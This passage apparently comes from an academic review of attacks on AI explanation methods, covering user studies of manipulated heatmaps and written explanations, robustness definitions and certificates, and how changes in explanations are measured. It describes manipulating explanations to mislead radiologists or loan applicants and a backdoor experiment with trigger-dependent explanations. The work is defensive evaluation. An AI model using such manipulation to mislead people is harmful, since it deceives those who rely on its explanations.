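Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran a more thorough experiment, although the flaws in their explanations were accidental. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. The advice came with a heatmap for 20 X-rays, a written explanation for 20, both for 20 and neither for 20. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

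The most dangerous combination was wrong advice with a mostly correct written explanation, which made participants 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation. True statements about an X-ray can therefore make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, so an attacker may not need to invent false evidence.

### Why one control group is not enough

If 45 per cent of people accept a wrong prediction after seeing a manipulated explanation, the attack may have had a large effect or none. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found that half of their 33 physicians trusted false AI diagnoses. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust.

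A test needs to compare people shown manipulated explanations with people shown honest ones and people shown none. All groups should see the same wrong predictions, and the honest explanation should be the explanation method's unmanipulated output for each prediction. Several of the experiments above paired honest explanations with right answers and manipulated ones with wrong answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of the wrong answer.

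These invented results show why both control groups matter. Each number is the share of people who accept a wrong prediction.

| No explanation | Honest explanation | Manipulated explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 45% | the manipulation persuades people |
| 45% | 30% | 45% | honest explanations expose errors, and the manipulation removes this benefit |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | any explanation persuades people, honest or not |

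The second pattern can happen. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions. The third is also realistic. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none, unless it is obviously false. Researchers can check for this by showing a fourth group a placebo explanation that contains no real information.

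Honest explanations may also tell people very little. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 crowdworkers used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on an image or on its caption. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If people learn nothing from an honest heatmap, an attacker can't deprive them of information by changing it, though a convincing false one could still mislead them.

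Seeing how a model works can even make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't.

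The result held when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices. The difference essentially disappeared when they pointed out that the flat was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people. Nobody manipulated anything in these experiments, so when a reader fails to notice an error under attack, the attacker isn't necessarily the cause.

### What to record

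The most direct test of deception is whether people accept a wrong prediction. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures this more precisely by having participants answer first and then counting false conflicts, in which someone who was right switches to the AI's wrong suggestion.

Asking participants for their own answer before they see the model can change the result. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants priced every flat before they saw the model. Those who were then shown its formula corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. If real users see the model's output straight away, at least some participants in the test should too.

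Researchers should also include correct predictions. If most predictions are wrong, as in *When AI Persuades*, participants may become more suspicious than they would be in real life. An attack can also succeed by making people reject a correct prediction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without written explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A study that tested only correct advice would have made the explanations seem purely helpful.

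Noticing manipulation is a separate outcome, and researchers have to ask about it directly. They also need to know how often people suspect unmanipulated explanations. If participants flag 40 per cent of manipulated explanations and 38 per cent of unmanipulated ones, they can barely tell the difference.

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) reports a survey that asked people whether images had been altered. They did little better than chance when the attack changed only the predicted class. They did much better when the attack also had to make the explanation fit the new class, because this required larger changes to the image. An attack can therefore pass every automatic check and still be visible to a person.

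Ratings of trust or satisfaction are easy to collect but can't replace these outcomes. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written explanations best, although these made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Conversely, clinicians in research cited by *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

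Self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. To show that an attack deceives radiologists, researchers should recruit radiologists and measure their unaided accuracy.

### How many participants?

Suppose 30 per cent of radiologists accept a wrong prediction with an honest explanation, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 45 per cent with a manipulated one. They choose a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent, which means that they would wrongly report a difference in 5 per cent of studies if there were none. They also choose a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person judges one wrong prediction, a standard formula for the number of people in each group is

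n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 159.4,

so the study needs 160 people per group, or 480 for three groups. With ten people per group, as in the bail study, it would detect this rise only about one time in ten. Lakkaraju and Bastani could manage with so few because their effect was about 60 percentage points. At the other extreme, confirming a difference as small as the 2.3 points in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would take about 7,000 people per group.

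Researchers can recruit fewer people if each one judges several wrong predictions. But ten answers from one person give less information than ten answers from ten people, because a trusting person will tend to accept all ten predictions. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Each group then needs 448 answers, which 45 people can provide. With ρ = 0.5, each group would need 88 people.

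If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, each person would need to see about 33 cases to encounter ten wrong predictions. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took roughly 40 seconds per X-ray, so 33 cases would take about 22 minutes. The results could still depend on which ten wrong predictions the researchers chose. Kayser and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that allows for differences between images as well as between people.

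### Are such studies too slow and costly?

Requiring a user study for every attack paper would be excessive. Researchers need ethical approval, a pilot study and participants, and the attack may be out of date by the time they finish. Badly run studies are also of little use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of explanations for clinicians and rated only eight (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

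The cost depends mostly on who takes part. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid $2.50 per person in their first experiment, and at that rate 480 lay people would cost $1,200 before fees. Experts cost far more, but large studies with them are possible. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 2,020 assessments and a group that received no explanations. It involved 101 radiologists, not far from the 135 people in the example above.

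Doshi-Velez and Kim's principle is that the evaluation should match the claim. This implies that researchers who claim only that they can change a heatmap don't need participants, but researchers who claim that the change deceives radiologists need them unless they use a proxy that has already been tested on similar readers.

One possible proxy is a computed score for how correct an explanation is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this on 200 people, who used explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well. Fewer did so when correctness was lower, but not every difference in correctness affected people's understanding. Two attacks with different scores may therefore deceive the same number of people.

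Another option is to simulate the reader. Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, then used it to design manipulated explanations. The network predicted individual decisions with only 65 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the explanations still influenced new participants on most tasks. It was trained on lay people's decisions, though, so it might not predict well how a doctor would react.

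Language models can also judge explanations. *When AI Persuades* used one to rate how trustworthy each explanation seemed, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human annotators on 756 examples. But the annotators were judging the quality of the explanations, so this agreement doesn't show that the model can predict who will be deceived.

Researchers could validate a proxy by using it to rank several attacks and then testing all of them on the same kind of reader. If the attacks that score higher also deceive more people, researchers could later use the proxy for similar readers and explanations without recruiting new participants.

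## Which definition of robustness is being tested?

Papers on defences often report that explanations have become more robust, which roughly means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Testing this requires a definition of robustness that specifies which inputs count as similar and how much their explanations may differ. Two teams that use different definitions can test the same two models and rank them in opposite orders, even if neither team makes a mistake.

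### The parts of a definition

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* builds definitions from a condition that selects pairs of inputs, x and x′, and a requirement that the explanations of every selected pair must meet. In the formulas below, d is the distance between two inputs, D is the explanation distance, and g(x) is short for g(f, x), because the model stays the same.

| Part | Option | Formula |
|---|---|---|
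| Which pairs count | nearby inputs | d(x, x′) ≤ δ |
| | inputs with the same predicted class | f(x) = f(x′) |
| | all inputs | no condition |
| What must hold | identical explanations | g(x) = g(x′) |
| | similar explanations | D(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ ε |
| | a Lipschitz bound | D(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′) |

Researchers can also require inputs to be both nearby and in the same class, which makes four conditions and twelve definitions in all. The same-class condition is useful because why an input was rejected is a different question from why one was approved, so the explanations may reasonably differ. The Lipschitz bound limits the change in the explanation to at most K times the distance between the inputs.

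The original formulas also let the researcher multiply one of the explanations by a positive number before comparing them, so only the relative sizes of the scores matter. If an attacker doubled all four scores on the loan form, these formulas would not count it as a change.

Noppel and Wressnegger consider three of the twelve definitions too strict to be useful. If all pairs must have identical explanations, every loan applicant gets the same one, and if they need only be similar, every applicant gets nearly the same one. If explanations must be identical within a class, the bank gives one reason for all rejections and another for all approvals. Requiring similar explanations within a class, which Noppel and Wressnegger don't rule out, seems almost as bad unless ε is large, because someone rejected for their debt and someone rejected for a short time in their job need different reasons.

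Requiring identical explanations only for nearby inputs also gives everyone the same explanation, if the requirement holds everywhere and the inputs vary continuously. A series of small steps can turn any application into any other, and the explanation cannot change at any step.

An explanation method that always returned the same scores would satisfy all twelve definitions. Robustness is therefore no evidence that an explanation is true, and a fairwashed explanation can be fully robust.

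### How one definition implies another

A model and explanation method that meet a requirement for all nearby pairs of inputs also meet it for nearby pairs in the same class, because the first group includes the second. Identical explanations also satisfy the similarity and Lipschitz requirements. If a Lipschitz bound K holds for all inputs up to δ apart, their explanations differ by at most Kδ, so the similarity requirement also holds for any ε ≥ Kδ.

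With K = 5 and δ = 8/255, explanations may differ by up to 5 × 8/255, or about 0.157. The lemma in the 2024 paper has the inequality the wrong way round, as ε ≤ Kδ, but its proof and diagram both give ε ≥ Kδ. Noppel corrects it in his thesis. A reader relying on the printed version might think that explanations in this example can't differ by more than 0.05, when they could differ by about three times as much.

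The implication doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose an explanation jumps by 0.1 between two inputs that are 0.001 apart. This is within the limit of 0.157, but a Lipschitz bound with K = 5 would allow a change of only 0.005.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure. A limit of 8/255 usually applies to each pixel value separately. If all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image change by that much, the Euclidean distance between the two images is about 12.2. With K = 5 and Euclidean distance, the explanations could then differ by up to 61. The choice of distance between explanations matters just as much.

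### Two properties called "attributional robustness"

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines attribution robustness as a Lipschitz bound, either near one input or for all inputs, and does not require the predicted class to stay the same. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same name for a different property, which is 1 minus the largest explanation distance among inputs that are within a distance limit and have the same predicted class. It also remarks that there is no agreed definition.

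Which model is better can depend on the definition used. In this invented example, the predicted class never changes, and no other nearby input has a larger ratio of explanation change to input change.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the explanation | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Distance between the inputs at that point | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Ivankay and colleagues' score (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
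| Smallest possible K (lower is better) | 5 | 100 |

Model B has the better score under the definition in *FAR*, while model A has a far better Lipschitz bound. The largest change in the explanation matters if nobody would notice any input change up to the distance limit, because an attacker can then use the whole limit. The ratio of explanation change to input change is more informative if smaller input changes are harder to notice.

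The definition of robustness has changed even within one research group. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) applied the group's earlier definition to text. Later that year, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a ratio, arguing that the earlier definition ignored how much the text had changed, but kept the same-class condition.

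In one example, two attacks altered a news item about Intel in different ways. The word scores before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.27 in one case and 0.28 in the other, so under the earlier definition the attacks are equally successful. But one altered text stayed closer to the original meaning, with a similarity of 0.98 and a ratio of 20, compared with 0.91 and 4 for the other.

These scores come from attacks, so they can make a model look more robust than it is. An attack shows that an explanation can change by a certain amount, but a stronger attack might change it more. The second attack on text outperformed the first, so the scores from the first had overstated robustness.

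### The defender's conflict

Choosing a definition also means choosing which attacker to stop. Noppel and Wressnegger show this with a defender who keeps changing the definition to deal with each new attacker. For the bank, the steps would be:

1. The bank expects prediction-preserving attacks, so it requires similar explanations for nearby applications with the same predicted class. A small change to a rejected application can no longer hide the debt that caused the rejection.
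2. A dual attacker changes the prediction as well, which the same-class condition leaves out. The bank drops that condition and requires similar explanations for all nearby applications.
3. This helps an explanation-preserving attacker. If a broker turns a rejection into an approval with a small change, the bank's own rule now ensures that the scores look normal.
4. To expose the broker, the bank requires the explanation to change by more than some threshold whenever the prediction changes. This helps a dual attacker who wants the explanation to be as different as possible.

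The bank can't simply adopt all of these rules. Near the boundary between approval and rejection, some almost identical applications get different predictions. If their explanations must differ by at most ε and also by more than a threshold of ε or higher, no explanation method can comply. A Lipschitz bound for all nearby pairs conflicts with any threshold, because it forces the explanations closer together as the applications get closer.

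Noppel and Wressnegger go further, writing that any of their definitions supports an explanation-preserving attacker. This seems too strong for definitions with a same-class condition, which require nothing when the prediction changes. A defence might still make explanations stable across the decision boundary as a side effect, so researchers should test for this stability.

The conflict is less severe if the bank can protect the prediction separately. If no change smaller than δ can alter the prediction for a given application, explanation-preserving and dual attacks smaller than δ are impossible, and the rule in the first step is enough. But this can't work for every application, because some will always be close to the decision boundary. For those, the bank has to decide which attack would do more harm.

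### Is the explanation method to blame?

Requiring the predicted class to stay the same still allows the model's output to change a great deal. A model might assign a diagnosis a probability of 99 per cent for one image and 51 per cent for another. If the explanation also changes, it may accurately reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests blame explanation methods for such changes. They propose that two inputs should count as similar only if the model also treats them alike. An input x′ is similar to x if

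|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where F is the model's raw score for the class it predicted for x, before conversion into a probability. Here δ limits the change in that score and ρ limits the distance between the inputs. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of similar inputs. A lower number is better.

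To find similar inputs, they trained a new generative adversarial network (GAN) for every image. A GAN pairs a network that produces images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. Training took about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. Random noise worked badly by comparison. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value led the model to misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85 per cent.

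That is a good reason to check the predictions when using noise. It is a weaker objection to attacks like the one by Ghorbani and colleagues, which already discard inputs whose predicted class has changed.

Kiourti and colleagues then compared explanation methods on pairs of models, one well trained and one trained for only one or two passes through the data. Their respective accuracies were 99.1 and 69.0 per cent on handwritten digits, 83.9 and 56.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 per cent on chest X-rays. They reasoned that a measure reflecting only the explanation method should rank the methods in the same order for both models.

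OSR did so on all three datasets, but an older measure, sensitivity, did not. Sensitivity is the largest change in explanation between an input and nearby training examples with the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the other. On the X-rays, a method called guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

This supports their criticism of sensitivity, but a stable ranking doesn't prove that OSR measures the right thing, because a method that always returned the same scores would rank first for every model. In their results, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity here means how well the scores predict the change in the model's output when features are removed. Integrated gradients had low robustness and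 higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity, which is a good reason to report both.

Their condition on the model's output is also looser than it sounds. They use δ = 5 for the generated images they show. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a fall of 5 can take a model from 99.3 per cent confidence in one of two classes to 50 per cent. The formula they print for training the GAN penalises only images whose score has fallen by less than δ, so the only limit on the fall is a separate term that keeps the predicted class the same.

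OSR is less suitable for measuring resistance to attacks because it is an average. If 999 similar inputs each change the explanation by 0.01 and one changes it by 0.9, the average is only about 0.011, but an attacker needs just that one input. An evaluation of attacks therefore has to look for the worst case. It also has to test the model and the explanation method together, because a radiologist is misled in the same way whichever is at fault. OSR may still help a developer choose between explanation methods.

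### Around one input or everywhere

Each definition in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme has a weaker version, in which x is fixed and the requirement applies only to pairs that include x, and a stronger version, in which it applies to every possible pair. Suppose the bank could prove that explanations are robust around 990 of 1,000 past applications. This would be useful against an attacker who has to work with whichever application comes in, but less useful against a broker who can look for clients whose applications resemble the other ten.

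*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) contains a proof that shows what a guarantee around one input involves. The paper first demonstrates an attack that makes the heatmap for one photograph, of a dog for example, look like the heatmap for another, such as one of a cat. The attack never changed the predicted class in tests on 100 images for each of six explanation methods.

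To explain why this is possible, they considered all inputs for which the model gives exactly the same score to the predicted class. These inputs form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, two nearby points can have very different gradients. For a gradient map scaled to length 1, they proved that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ |λ| · s(x, x′) ≤ βC · s(x, x′).

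Here λ is the strongest curvature of the surface near x, and s is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. C depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply its activation function bends.

If the curvature is at most 5 and the path is 0.03 long, the two gradient maps can differ by at most 0.15. But the path can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs. With a path of 0.3, the limit rises to 1.5, which guarantees little because two maps of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

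The proof assumes that the network uses softplus, a smooth activation function, that the gradient does not get too close to zero, and that the part of the surface near x is in one piece. Most image networks use ReLU, which has a sharp kink. ReLU corresponds to softplus with an infinite β, so the formula gives no finite limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network, with β around 1. The explanation then describes a slightly different network from the original.

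Noppel points out that this guarantee doesn't easily extend to all inputs. A distance limit that keeps the surface in one piece around one input may be too large around another, and there may be no single limit above zero that works everywhere. He writes that Dombrowski and colleagues overlooked this. Their theorem is still correct because it concerns only the neighbourhood of one input.

Some guarantees hold for all inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant K is at most 2F/σ², where F is the largest possible size of the model's output and σ is the amount of noise. With F = 1 and σ = 0.1, K could be as high as 200. Doubling the noise lowers this limit to 50.

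### What certificates cover

A certificate is a guarantee computed for a particular input. Researchers usually calculate the values of δ, ε or K that they can guarantee, rather than checking whether a fixed definition holds.

For ReLU networks, Lee and colleagues calculated a distance within which the network is exactly linear. The gradient can't change within that distance, so the gradient map stays identical. This is the strongest of the three requirements, but it applies only to gradient maps.

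*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) instead guarantees that at least a certain number of the highest-scoring features stay at the top. For example, at least eight of the top ten features will remain there if the gap between the eighth and twelfth scores is too large for any change within the distance limit to close. This is because three features can drop out only if one ranked eighth or higher falls below one ranked lower than twelfth.

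They compute the scores by averaging over noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The guarantee was useless for ordinary SmoothGrad because, with the usual 50 copies, the gap had to be at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies reduced the uncertainty but still didn't give satisfactory guarantees. They got useful results only after replacing the scores in each copy with 1 for the highest-scoring features and 0 for the rest.

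Their main ImageNet results use a Euclidean distance limit of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could change at most 58 of the 150,528 values by one step each. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed their attacker to change every value by eight steps, so the certificate does not cover that attack.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee for each pixel. They add noise to an image many times and record how often each pixel is among, say, the top 10 per cent. A pixel that gets the same label in more than a share τ of the copies counts as certified, either as important or as unimportant. The other pixels get no guarantee. The label of a certified pixel can't change within a Euclidean distance of

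R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, R is about 0.17.

Noppel's 2026 thesis lists guarantees for methods that don't use gradients as an open question. Anani and colleagues have answered part of it, since two of their 12 explanation methods only cover up parts of the image and observe the output. But the guarantee applies to the map of certified labels, not the original scores, so a hospital relying on it would have to show radiologists that map.

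Certificates can also be too cautious to be useful. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing methods for relying on heavily smoothed models, which reduces accuracy, and proposes a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) becomes trivial if the only known upper limit on an explanation's scores is extremely large. Computed limits on how much an explanation can change can still be informative. In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), models whose explanations changed less under attack tended to have lower computed limits.

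These certificates all guarantee stability, which doesn't help the bank catch a broker who wants the explanation to look normal. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead guarantees, for text classifiers, that at least a certain share of the features an attacker has altered will appear among those the explanation lists as important. That share rises when the explanation lists more features and falls when the attacker can alter more features.

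## How should a change in an explanation be measured?

Most of the robustness definitions in the previous section contain an explanation distance D, and Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* leaves the choice of D to the researcher. (Which pairs of inputs to compare is a separate choice.) The researcher has many options. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts measures for evaluating explanations, drawn from 362 publications, into 41 groups. Five measures are common in work on attacks, and they can differ on which of two attacks changed an explanation more.

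### Five common measures

In these formulas, a₁, …, aₙ are the scores of n features before the attack and b₁, …, bₙ are their scores afterwards.

| Measure | Formula | Value if nothing changed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² | 0 | the order of the features |
| Cosine similarity | Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖) | 1 | the overall size of the scores |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)] | 1 | what the highlighted area means |
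| Top-k overlap | features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 1 | order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Kendall rank correlation | (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs | 1 | the size of the scores, and where in the ranking a swap happens |

SSIM comes from research on image quality and combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure. In its formula, μ is an average, σ² a variance and σ_ab the covariance of the two maps, while C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Researchers usually compute SSIM in small windows and average the results. Noppel converts it into a distance, DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2, where 0 means the maps are identical and 0.5 means they have no structural similarity.

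SSIM accounts for human vision, but it can't show whether a doctor would read two heatmaps differently. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which used SSIM alongside other measures, noted that researchers were still working out how to quantify human visual perception.

Papers can also use the same name for different formulas. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the share of feature pairs that keep their order. That share runs from 0 to 1, while the usual correlation runs from −1 to 1, so a share of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. The paper's printed formula also counts only pairs in which the feature listed first has the higher score, so two identical explanations get 0 if the features are listed from lowest to highest score.

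### Two changes to one loan explanation

Suppose the loan form has a fifth entry, savings, and the original scores are 0.40 for debt, 0.30 for income, 0.20 for time in job, 0.06 for postcode and 0.04 for savings. Version P swaps the scores for debt and income. Version Q swaps the scores for time in job and savings.

| | Debt | Income | Time in job | Postcode | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
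| P | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In P, two scores move by 0.10 each, so the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.01)/5 = 0.004. In Q, two scores move by 0.16 each, so the error is 0.01024. P reverses one of the ten pairs of features, so Kendall's correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Q reverses three pairs, because postcode now ranks above time in job and savings ranks above both. Its correlation is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

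| Measure | P | Q | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.004 | 0.01024 | Q |
| Cosine similarity | 0.966 | 0.913 | Q |
| SSIM over the whole list, without the constants | 0.895 | 0.731 | Q |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.4 | Q |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 2/3 | Q |
| Same top feature? | no | yes | P |

Q is the larger change by all five measures. But if the bank tells applicants only the main reason for a rejection, Q has no effect on them. With P, applicants hear that their income was the main problem when it was their debt, and may look for a better-paid job instead of paying off a loan.

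Even the choice of k can decide the result. The top-1 overlap is 0 for P and 1 for Q, the top-2 overlap is 1 for both, and Q looks worse only when k is 3 or more.

The swap in P lowers Kendall's correlation so little because the measure counts every pair of features equally. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the top two features gives the same value as swapping the bottom two, and that a single swap matters less as the list gets longer. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, but the same swap in a list of 26 lowers it only to about 0.994.

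Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. It calculates the overlap of the top 1, the top 2 and so on, then averages these with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. With p = 0.8, RBO is 0.80 for P and 0.93 for Q, so P is now the larger change, as it is for any value of p.

The distance should therefore follow from what the reader sees:

| What the reader sees | A suitable main measure |
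|---|---|
| only the main reason | how often the top feature changes |
| three reasons in no particular order | top-3 overlap |
| a ranked list | rank-biased overlap |
| bars showing what counted for and against | change in signed scores, with changes of sign reported separately |
| a heatmap | change in the areas the reader uses, alongside SSIM |

Rankings can exaggerate small differences. If debt scored 0.351 and income 0.349, a tiny change could swap them, although either would be a fair main reason. The evaluation should still count the swap, because it changes the reason the bank gives the applicant. But it should also report the gap between the two scores. If such near-ties are common, the bank has good reason to show applicants both factors.

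Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever makes their attack or defence look best. They should also report other measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. It bases this on research by Tomsett and colleagues on faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model. They found that the explanation method ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked lowest on another.

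### Normalisation

Researchers often rescale explanations before comparing them, and this can change the result as much as the choice of measure. In his backdoor experiments, Noppel subtracted each explanation's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Another common method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Version P is the same under both scaling methods, but its mean squared error rises from 0.004 to 0.21 with the first and to 0.031 with the second. A squared error therefore means little unless the paper reports how the scores were scaled.

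Stretching can also turn a trivial change into a large one. Swapping the first and last of five nearly equal scores (0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19) gives a squared error of 0.00016, far smaller than P's. After stretching, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the same swap gives an error of 0.4, about 13 times P's. Again, which error is right depends on the display. If the software stretches every heatmap to the full range of colours, the reader sees the large change.

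Some researchers also ignore the signs of the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports one rank correlation with the signs and another on absolute values. Comparing absolute values would miss an attack that changes the score for debt from −0.40 to 0.40, even though the applicant would now read that their debt counted in their favour.

### How much do measures disagree in practice?

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of similarity measure affects an attack's success rate. They attacked LIME explanations of a language model that classified tweets and descriptions of symptoms. The attack replaced words with similar ones while keeping the predicted class, and it succeeded if the similarity between the explanations before and after the change fell below a threshold. They generated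 50 examples for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset.

With a threshold of 50 per cent on the symptom descriptions, they obtained these success rates:

| Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% |
| Jaccard index (shared words divided by all words in either list) | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule (total change in rank) | 92% |
| RBO with p = 0.5 | 24% |
| RBO with p = 0.9 | 8% |
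| Weighted Jaccard index | 2% |

A reader would conclude from the top row that LIME is useless under attack, and from the bottom row that it is almost immune. An earlier study, *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), likewise concluded that a poor measure can make an explanation method look weaker or more resilient than it is.

Each of the six measures also guided the search for words to replace, though, so the rates in each row come from a different attack, not from rescoring the same altered texts. A similarity of 50 per cent is also stricter on some measures than on others.

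The 100 per cent figure needs particular caution because Burger and colleagues attribute it mostly to LIME's own randomness, not to the attack. Also, their formula for "Kendall" counts the positions at which two lists differ instead of the pairs of features that change order. If the top feature in a list of five drops to the bottom and the others each move up one place, every position differs, but six of the ten pairs keep their order. Their finding that the measure is too sensitive therefore applies to this formula and not necessarily to the usual one.

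Text raises a further difficulty because the attack changes the features themselves. In one example from Burger and colleagues, "vomit" became "puked", and a measure that requires identical words counts this as a lost reason, although a reader would probably see the same reason in different words. They therefore propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

On images, Noppel compared 20 heatmaps with a target that highlighted a square. Mean squared error and Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, gave almost the same ranking of the heatmaps, but SSIM gave a different one. The SSIM score for similarity to the target was higher for the heatmap with a squared error of 0.04 (0.81) than for those with errors of 0.02 (0.78) and 0.03 (0.69).

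The measure an attacker optimises can also affect whether the attack works. Noppel trained a network to show one of four shapes as its explanation, depending on which of four triggers was in the image. For gradient maps, this worked when he trained with mean squared error. When he trained with DSSIM, the distances to the four shapes stayed between 0.49 and 0.50, which means almost no similarity. If he had tried only DSSIM, he might have concluded that gradient maps resist this attack.

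Defenders face a similar problem because they can't train a network directly on Kendall's correlation, which changes in jumps. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) suggests training with cosine similarity instead, and proves that a higher cosine similarity implies a higher expected Kendall correlation. This holds on average but not for every explanation. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on the loan form keep the original order, so their Kendall correlation is 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.83. Version P has a lower Kendall correlation but a higher cosine similarity.

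#### Where to set the threshold

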